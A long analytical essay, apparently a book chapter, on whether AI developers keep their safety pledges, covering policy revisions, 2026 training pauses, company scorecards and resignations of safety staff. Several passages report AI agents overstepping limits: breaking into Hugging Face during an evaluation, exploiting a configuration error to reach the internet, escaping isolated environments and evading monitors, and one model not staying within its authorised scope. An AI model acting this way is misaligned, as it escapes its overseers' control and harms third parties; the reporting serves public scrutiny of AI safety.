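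| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework: stronger safeguards for a Critical model | During development and before release | In August and September 2026 OpenAI delayed parts of its work on Astra, added safeguards and then released the model | The safeguards had reduced the risk enough |

OpenAI's promise of 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 is hard to check, even though it contains a number, because the company never said how it would divide that power between the four years. It could have claimed to be saving most of it for the end. About half a dozen unnamed people told *Fortune* that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more computing power. OpenAI could have answered them by publishing the amounts. The company has expanded so much since July 2023 that a fifth of what it had then would now be a small part of its total. Cost is a poor excuse for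 failing to keep the promise, because keeping it became cheaper every year.

In Seoul the companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. That amounts to a pledge to pause, and several companies' later conduct is hard to reconcile with it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had replaced them with anything durable.

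The missing model reports are less serious, and some of the companies' excuses are better than others. The companies promised these reports in commitments that the White House obtained in 2023, which covered only models more powerful than those already available. GPT-4.1 arguably fell outside that description. Gemini 2.5 Pro led public rankings when Google released it, and people used it even though Google called it experimental. A delay of three weeks probably harmed nobody. But a report takes little work compared with training a model, so a company that publishes one late gives its critics some reason to doubt that it will meet more demanding deadlines.

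Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 is the best example of a kept promise. The company applied the safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. But eight days earlier, it had made the promise somewhat easier to keep by amending a footnote about which thieves ASL-3 security must be able to stop. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes, the amendment extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. The company called this a minor revision, although an obvious way to steal a model is through employees who have access to it.

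The same log lists small breaches that Anthropic found in its first year under the framework. For example, one round of tests was three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models less safe. It was under no pressure to publish the list, which suggests that somebody there was checking. It responded to the late tests by lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six.

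### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic used to call its policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund show that the commitment always had an exception. In 2023 the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, extended it to any case in which a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the pledge was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

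Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to the existing ASL-3 safeguards, but protecting model weights against theft by a hostile state, which it had earlier promised for more capable models, is now a recommendation for the industry.

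A less noticed change concerned AI systems that do AI research. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a case that it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that it was becoming harder to be confident about this. Two weeks later the company replaced the threshold with a higher one, a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and dropped the promise to make such a case. It did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched an earlier model.

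In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers models used only inside the company if they pose significant extra risk. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets and not hard commitments, and it has met several of them early or on time. One goal was to build a system that could find ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The company finished this in October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Another goal, a policy framework on the pace of AI development, is due on 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

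Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but viewed it more favourably as they studied it. They value the Risk Reports because no other leading developer explains in a structured way why it decided to proceed. But they point out that admitting an unacceptable risk in a report and then releasing the model will never alarm people as much as a pause would have. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and outside review of the reports is required only in narrow circumstances. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission from commercial pressure, the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers.

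### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI was the first company to face the top level of its own safety framework, which it calls Critical. On the night of 6 August 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it was still preparing, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. It confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

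The evidence was strong. OpenAI gave Astra 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in the software that runs code inside web browsers and asked it to turn them into working attacks. While doing this, the model also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate assessment led by experts, it built an attack that took control of a browser, and then of the whole computer, when the browser opened a single file.

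OpenAI had meanwhile delayed parts of Astra's development, including a two-week pause in some training, and strengthened its safeguards. It reported these results against its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Share of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help that the model refused | 59% | 91.5% |
| Share of tests in which the model attacked the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task | 56% | 0% |

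The second test imitated an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI also added a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and stops actions that look unauthorised, and at first it limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

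OpenAI broadly did what its framework required, and it told the public about the danger within a day. But it wrote the threshold and ran the tests itself, and it was also the one that decided, 25 days after it first raised the alarm, that the safeguards were sufficient. The perfect score on the second test is less reassuring if Astra could recognise that the test imitated a well-known incident.

The original framework also set a plainer standard. In 2023 OpenAI scored each model's risk before and after safeguards, and promised to release only models that scored medium or below after them. In April 2025 it replaced this with a judgement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it used those words for Astra. It did not publish a score for Astra on the old scale, so outsiders can tell that OpenAI followed its current rules but not whether it kept its original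 promise.

### Scoring the companies

Systematic scoring avoids cherry-picking by critics or companies. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight 2023 commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions in the commitments' own words. They answered these questions using all 16 signatories' public documents up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-question pairs, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

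The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple, which had signed a year later than most, came last with 13%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the others.

A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that protects its model weights well but says nothing about it gets the same score as one that doesn't protect them. This probably makes some companies look worse than they are. Other scoring choices make companies look better than they are. The average for watermarking was 92%, mainly because companies that make no audio or images passed automatically. Meta received credit for protecting children through its partnerships, although encryption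 on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The study also doesn't show whether companies acted because of their promises or would have done the same without them.

The *AI Safety Index* is broader and relies more on judgement. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, including answers to a survey that five of the nine companies returned. The expert panel then graded each company in six areas on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the results.

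| Company | Overall score | Safety framework | Preparation for extreme risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Four of the nine companies had no safety framework. The expert panel complained that thresholds in the existing frameworks were rarely numerical, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell when a company has crossed one. The panel also found that authority to stop a release was weak. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear who could stop a release without the agreement of senior executives, and xAI had no procedure linking thresholds to release decisions.

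The Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and companies earn credit on two of its index's indicators by answering the institute's survey and by endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Its experts also had to assume that official company reports were truthful. More importantly, the index measures the quality of companies' practices, whereas Wang and colleagues graded whether companies had done what they said. Anthropic can therefore rank first on the index despite having withdrawn a promise, and DeepSeek can fail without having broken any. Both assessments found that the biggest American developers do better than the rest, but that none of them does well.

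### How much a kept or broken promise shows

The White House scores are consistent with companies mainly keeping the promises that suited them. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also advertises the models. A company that intended to ignore safety would still have done this, so these reports have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insider threats. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real resources or authority.

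ASL-3 is stronger evidence, but Anthropic says it put the safeguards in place "at reasonable costs", and a less careful company might have done the same, because it too would have been reluctant to let a customer build weapons. OpenAI's treatment of Astra caused delays and irritated customers, but the Critical label also advertised the model as exceptionally powerful, so OpenAI lost less than it might seem.

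Anthropic made the clearest sacrifice when it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. A company that cared only about revenue would have been much less likely to do this. But the index's reviewers criticised Anthropic's other military work, and the refusal concerned how people use AI rather than a safety framework, so it is only indirect evidence of whether Anthropic would hold back a system that it might not be able to control.

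Dario Amodei has claimed that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even though it hurts the company in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

How much a broken promise should change someone's p(doom) depends on how much they had trusted the promise. Suppose one person thought Anthropic's pledge to pause would last in 70% of the futures in which humanity survives and 40% of those in which it does not. Withdrawing the pledge is then twice as likely in the futures in which humanity does not survive (60% against 30%), so the withdrawal should raise a p(doom) of 50% to 67%. A more cynical person who had put the two chances at 10% and 5% should move only from 50% to 51%. If Anthropic had paused,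 however, the cynic's p(doom) should have fallen to 33%. Like the cynic, Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, which is partly why the withdrawal troubled them less than it did others.

### Revision from ignorance and revision under pressure

Anthropic has a serious defence. It wrote its policy when language models were little more than chatbots, and it could not have known how hard it would be to tell whether a model had reached a threshold. The research institute RAND has since described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible", and thinks it will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy. Williams and Freund add that keeping the pledge and then using the exception would have tempted the company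 to understate the risk its models added. They prefer an open change to a promise that nobody expects to be kept. A company also needs to be able to revise its rules to correct mistakes in them.

Critics can reply that ignorance was only part of Anthropic's explanation. In a statement to Business Insider, relayed by Firstpost, the company also attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a pledge to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when competitors make pausing expensive. Pessimists had predicted that companies would abandon such promises at about the time they began to matter. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders now consider the commitment broken, and that some of them think no developer's safety commitments are worth anything.

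The direction of the changes can help decide between these accounts. A company that is only learning should find some of its rules too loose and others too strict. Anthropic has both tightened and relaxed its rules. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction, and its Risk Reports and the new powers of its trust are stricter than anything in the first version. But most of the additions concern reporting and oversight, while the rules it relaxed include those most likely to have delayed a model: the pause, the protection against theft by states and the case it had to make before relying on AI researchers. Ignorance explains some of this, especially where the required security does not exist, but commercial pressure explains the overall pattern better.

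That pressure applies to every developer, so Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta probably weakened their pledges for the same reason. The changes are better evidence about the race than about the sincerity of the people who wrote the policies. Williams and Freund conclude that if Anthropic believes competition prevents any company from pausing alone, then by its own reasoning it should push harder for laws that would make them all pause.

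## Competition, spending and the pauses of 2026

Anthropic gave competition as one reason for dropping its pledge to pause. The first company to build a much better model gains customers, investors and influence. If that model causes a catastrophe, everyone suffers, including the companies that were careful. A developer that pauses to make its model safer therefore bears all the losses from the delay but shares the benefit with the rest of the world, and a rival that did not pause may overtake it.

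### Why cautious companies also race

Some made-up numbers show how strong this pressure is. Suppose two companies are level, and each must decide whether to spend three extra months on safety. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both take the time, 15% if only one does, and 20% if neither does. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of ending up in the lead, but a company that delays alone has only a 10% chance. The table gives one company's chance of leading in a world that has avoided catastrophe:

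| | Rival takes the three months | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Company takes the three months | 45% | 8.5% |
| Company does not | 76.5% | 40% |

The company improves its chance by skipping the safety work, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore skip it and end up with a 40% chance, instead of the 45% they would have had if both had done it. A company that cares about more than winning might still do the safety work, but with these numbers it would have to consider a safe future led by its rival at least 86% as good as one it led itself.

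An agreement would leave both companies better off, as long as each could check that the other was keeping it. OpenAI described the same problem in an essay of 30 November 2026. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* reports that OpenAI called for shared standards so that more cautious companies are not put at a "competitive disadvantage". OpenAI also said that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

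Dario Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the leading company has the most influence of this kind, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore encouraging its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that the safety gains don't justify this if even the best company's safety is inadequate.

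In 2022, Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected this kind of competition, so anyone who agreed with them had already factored a race into their p(doom). Suppose developers race in 90% of the futures in which humanity survives and in 99% of those in which it does not. Seeing them race would then raise a p(doom) of 50% only to 52%, while seeing them hold back would lower it to 9%. The pauses of 2026 could therefore change an estimate much more than the race itself.

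### Spending and releases

It is easier to predict that AI companies will race than how fast they will go. After their first-quarter results in 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for the year, 77% more than in 2025, according to a count in Tom's Hardware. On 19 November, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market flotation in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Investors expect a return on these sums, which makes delay more expensive.

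New models arrived every few weeks in the autumn. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, seven weeks later. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

It is harder to tell whether companies have cut their safety testing short, because they seldom publish how long the testing took. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after confirming its Critical rating. Work on safeguards had taken most of August, so the two days don't measure the testing time, but outsiders had almost no time to examine the safety case before customers had the model.

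### The incidents and the first pauses

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that by 18 August, OpenAI had paused part of its frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause applied to reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on models meant for release. It lasted two weeks, and OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had caused similar but less serious incidents, said in a post of 31 August that it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

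On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI started its delayed run, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on its most capable models and stopped running them internally. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems, reached the live internet, and found ways to communicate when they were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI made repairs, restricted internet access and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping.

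OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That claim does not rule out routes that take more effort to exploit, and it assumes the monitors work. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research published the results of their earlier test of OpenAI's monitoring. One weakness they found could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but the two organisations had not verified this.

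OpenAI also held back a finished product. On 28 September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had called the previous version the company's most aligned model, citing a perfect score for staying within its limits in a test based on the Hugging Face incident. The GPT-6.1 results suggest that one model's perfect score is a poor guide to how the next will behave.

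### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. METR's later finding of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic was partly about this process. The second reason was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents that was just as misaligned but more capable could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

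Amodei wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study these faults directly. He believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well.

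He wanted to place outside evaluators inside companies, and he wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He also wanted those countries to seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. He did not propose to halt training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wanted to keep advanced chips from China, so that China would not overtake the United States during a slowdown.

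Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to "pace the frontier". According to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), Bloomberg had reported the day before the essay appeared that he told OpenAI's staff the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers. Doing so together would remove the competitive disadvantage, but it also lets each company wait for the others to act. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support, as Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

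Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little about recursive self-improvement, because a company can use a model for its own research without selling it. Mark Zuckerberg was the least persuaded. He implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported on 15 September.

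### What developers had agreed by December

In October Altman explained to OpenAI's staff three proposals for slowing down that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's ‘Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would soon discover how hard it is to get every leading developer to agree on one.

On 30 November OpenAI made its own proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. It called for limits on how far superintelligent AI may exceed human ability, and for proof of sufficient safeguards before a model crosses each threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text, though its chief scientist has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a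 las personas* points out that the proposal did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to one that did not.

Amodei, writing the same day, welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure but wanted Congress to set the rules. The two leading companies therefore publicly agreed that AI development needs limits, but neither had accepted one that anyone else could enforce. Mowshowitz adds that neither company has yet given outside evaluators the full employee-like access that Amodei and Altman promised.

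Meanwhile the race continued. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released with a High rating for AI self-improvement, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters in response to its new models' risk ratings. But Astra can help with the kind of research that Amodei had given as his first reason for slowing down, and OpenAI released it about two months after Altman had agreed with him.

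### Anthropic's delay in November

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and the company would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models.

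During the pause, the company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security, began moving more than 100 other employees, and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. However, UA.News notes that smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some of the lost time.

Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic will decide when the work is finished. The company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, which it described as a business risk. That disclosure makes the delay more credible, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, but Anthropic presented the same decision as a risk before its flotation and as leadership afterwards. Its shares rose about 7% on the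 morning of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of the announcement's effect, though investors clearly did not treat a six-week delay as a disaster.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this offer hopelessly inadequate. In September he had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure for Amodei's proposal.

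Häggström assumes that once AI is improving itself, it will need six more generations to reach a dangerous level, an assumption he considers optimistic. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to between 12 and 18 months. Only the proposed law would therefore add the extra year or more that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. Both totals probably overstate the delay, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited.

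### Stopping at danger, or stopping after harm

On an optimistic reading, these decisions show that developers stop when they see danger. A sceptic would say that they stop briefly once harm has occurred, repair whatever failed, and carry on. The record for 2026 contains support for both views:

| Episode | What the company held back | How long | What prompted it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
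| Anthropic, February | Release of Mythos | About four months | Danger of public access | Release in June |
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Agents' escape and attack | Release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier reinforcement learning and outside cyber tests | Several weeks | Incidents in its own tests | Release of Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
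| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model's access to the internet | Training resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Failure in internal tests | Release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No specific incident | Due to start in January |

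OpenAI's August and September pauses fit the sceptical reading. Each followed an incident and ended within weeks, and the first pause did not prevent the second incident. But OpenAI looked for flaws well beyond the configuration error that led to the September pause, and it told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company concerned only with appearances might have fixed the error and resumed the next day.

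The decisions about Mythos and GPT-6.1 fit the optimistic reading better. Both companies held back a valuable model before it had harmed the public. Tech Trenches reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. However, an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. Withholding a model from release also does not stop a company from using it in its own research.

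Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence that a developer will slow down before anything goes wrong, because it interrupts work on a more capable model. But the summer's incidents helped persuade Amodei that companies had to slow down, so the delay was partly a response to earlier harm.

The pauses put both companies at a real but limited disadvantage. OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost", without giving a figure. Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a typical lead is three months, OpenAI's 11-day pause equals about an eighth of it and Anthropic's six-week delay nearly half. A careless company would be reluctant to give up half its lead, so Anthropic's delay is the stronger evidence of care. Extending the delay in January while a rival was overtaking Anthropic would be much stronger evidence.

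In every case the company itself decided to stop and chose when to start again. The record is therefore evidence about the judgement of two leading AI companies. Their restraint does not bind other companies, as Google's four releases in about five weeks show.

### Whether the incident cancels the good news

A pause after a public incident is only slightly more likely in futures where humanity survives than in those where it does not. Even a reckless company would stop to find out what had happened, because customers and officials would demand an explanation and the same fault might damage its own systems next. If OpenAI would pause after such an incident in 95% of the futures where humanity survives and 80% of those where it does not, the pause would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.2.

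The pause would not have happened without the incident, so both count as evidence. If incidents like the Hugging Face attack happen in 40% of surviving futures and 60% of doomed ones, the incident and the pause together are about 0.8 times as likely in surviving futures as in doomed ones, and a p(doom) of 50% rises to 56%. If such incidents are equally common in both, perhaps because nobody can develop powerful agents without a few accidents, only the pause changes the estimate, and p(doom) falls from 50% to 46%. The response was close to what most people would have expected, so whether the episode is good or bad news depends mainly on what the incident shows about AI.

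There is a serious case that the incident was bad news. OpenAI's agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task, and Amodei fears that more capable agents with the same faults would do far more damage. People who had believed that current models were well aligned should have become more worried, while those who had predicted this kind of behaviour since 2022 had less reason to change their estimates.

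The incident was also a failure that people survived and could learn from. Yudkowsky's argument allows for such failures, but he expects the lessons to stop working once a system is powerful enough to kill everyone. The Hugging Face attack led to better tests, repairs and a public argument for slowing down. But another OpenAI model reached the internet three weeks after the company restarted its largest training run, and GPT-6.1 had trouble staying within its limits soon after its predecessor had passed a test of that ability. Developers were learning from their accidents, but so far the repairs had not carried over reliably from one model to the next.

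## Departures and warnings from safety staff

Most of what the public knows about a company's pauses and repairs comes from the company itself. Employees who resign can give a second account. These are the best-known cases since 2024:

| When | Who left | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI | He had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI |
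| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist | He made no public complaint about safety |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Sutskever | Safety had taken second place to products |
| August 2024 | John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder | He wanted to concentrate on alignment |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, head of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team | He wanted to publish freely and be more independent |
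| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" |
| By October 2026 | David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports at OpenAI | OpenAI took too little care as it rushed between launches |

OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team, to which it had promised computing power in 2023, soon after Sutskever and Leike left. Sutskever's reasons for leaving are hard to separate from company politics. As a board member, he had helped remove Sam Altman in November 2023, and 24tv.ua's *OpenAI продовжує трясти* notes that he later regretted this and reportedly never resumed his duties.

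OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how well prepared the company and the world were for AGI, when Brundage left. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would disagree.

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson said the researchers on cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). A company can close a team and continue its work, so a closure shows little unless the people who did the work say it has suffered.

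### What a resignation can reveal

Employees see unreleased models, internal test results and arguments over launch dates. Their warnings are more credible when they give up money to speak, because someone who did not believe the warning would be unlikely to do so. The clearest example is Kokotajlo, who refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticising OpenAI. He expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

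Coxon also gave up shares when he resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before any of them would have vested, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. But he kept his shares in OpenAI, where he had worked for longer. In November he called them "blood money" and said he liked money, then promised, after public ridicule, to give their whole value to AI safety organisations (The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, 2026). Critics saw hypocrisy in this, but the shares also make his original warning a little more credible, since he was accusing a company whose success would have made him rich.

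A sacrifice is evidence that a person is sincere, though not that they are right. Coxon worked on pretraining, not safety, and told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, though he feared it would. He also said that current models pose no risk of extinction, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He did not claim to have seen a secret test result that would alarm outsiders.

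Coxon described how his colleagues think. He said many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he said, but they believed that no one else would act responsibly and so they had to develop powerful AI first. If he is right, some developers believe that AI might kill them and continue anyway, as the Effective Altruism Forum writer came to suspect.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, confirmed this the next day. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). This is better evidence for Yudkowsky's point 42 than Coxon's resignation, because finding such a plan is part of Hubinger's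 job and he had no obvious reason to understate his employer's progress two months before it went public. Other people had resigned with similar warnings, but according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), it was new for important staff still at the company to agree in public.

Robinson was better placed than Coxon to judge a company's safety work because, in three and a half years at OpenAI, he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. Gulf News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, calls for nuclear-level AI safeguards* summarises his essay in *The Atlantic*, which criticises OpenAI's habit of releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote, and called for the layers of protection that nuclear power stations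 and airlines use. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule.

OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It did so in 2026, but two of the pauses began only after its agents had escaped, and Robinson was criticising that approach. His complaint also resembles Yudkowsky's warning about trial and error. Robinson had spent years applying the rules meant to prevent this, so his loss of confidence in them counts for more than an outsider's would.

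### The agreements that kept former staff quiet

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the promise could lose shares they had already earned.

Altman apologised. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision. But *Vox* then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Later that month the company released most former employees from the promise.

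Under such terms, silence is almost no evidence that a company is careful. Suppose four people leave a reckless company with serious concerns, and each has a 50% chance of speaking out if free to do so. All four will stay silent only 6% of the time. If a contract cuts each person's chance of speaking out to 5%, all four will stay silent 81% of the time. Former employees of a careful company have nothing to report, so they stay silent with or without the contract. Silence is therefore 16 times as likely from a careful company as from a reckless one without the contract, but only 1.2 times as likely with it. Anyone who was reassured before May 2024 by how few former OpenAI employees complained should have become much less reassured when they learned of the terms.

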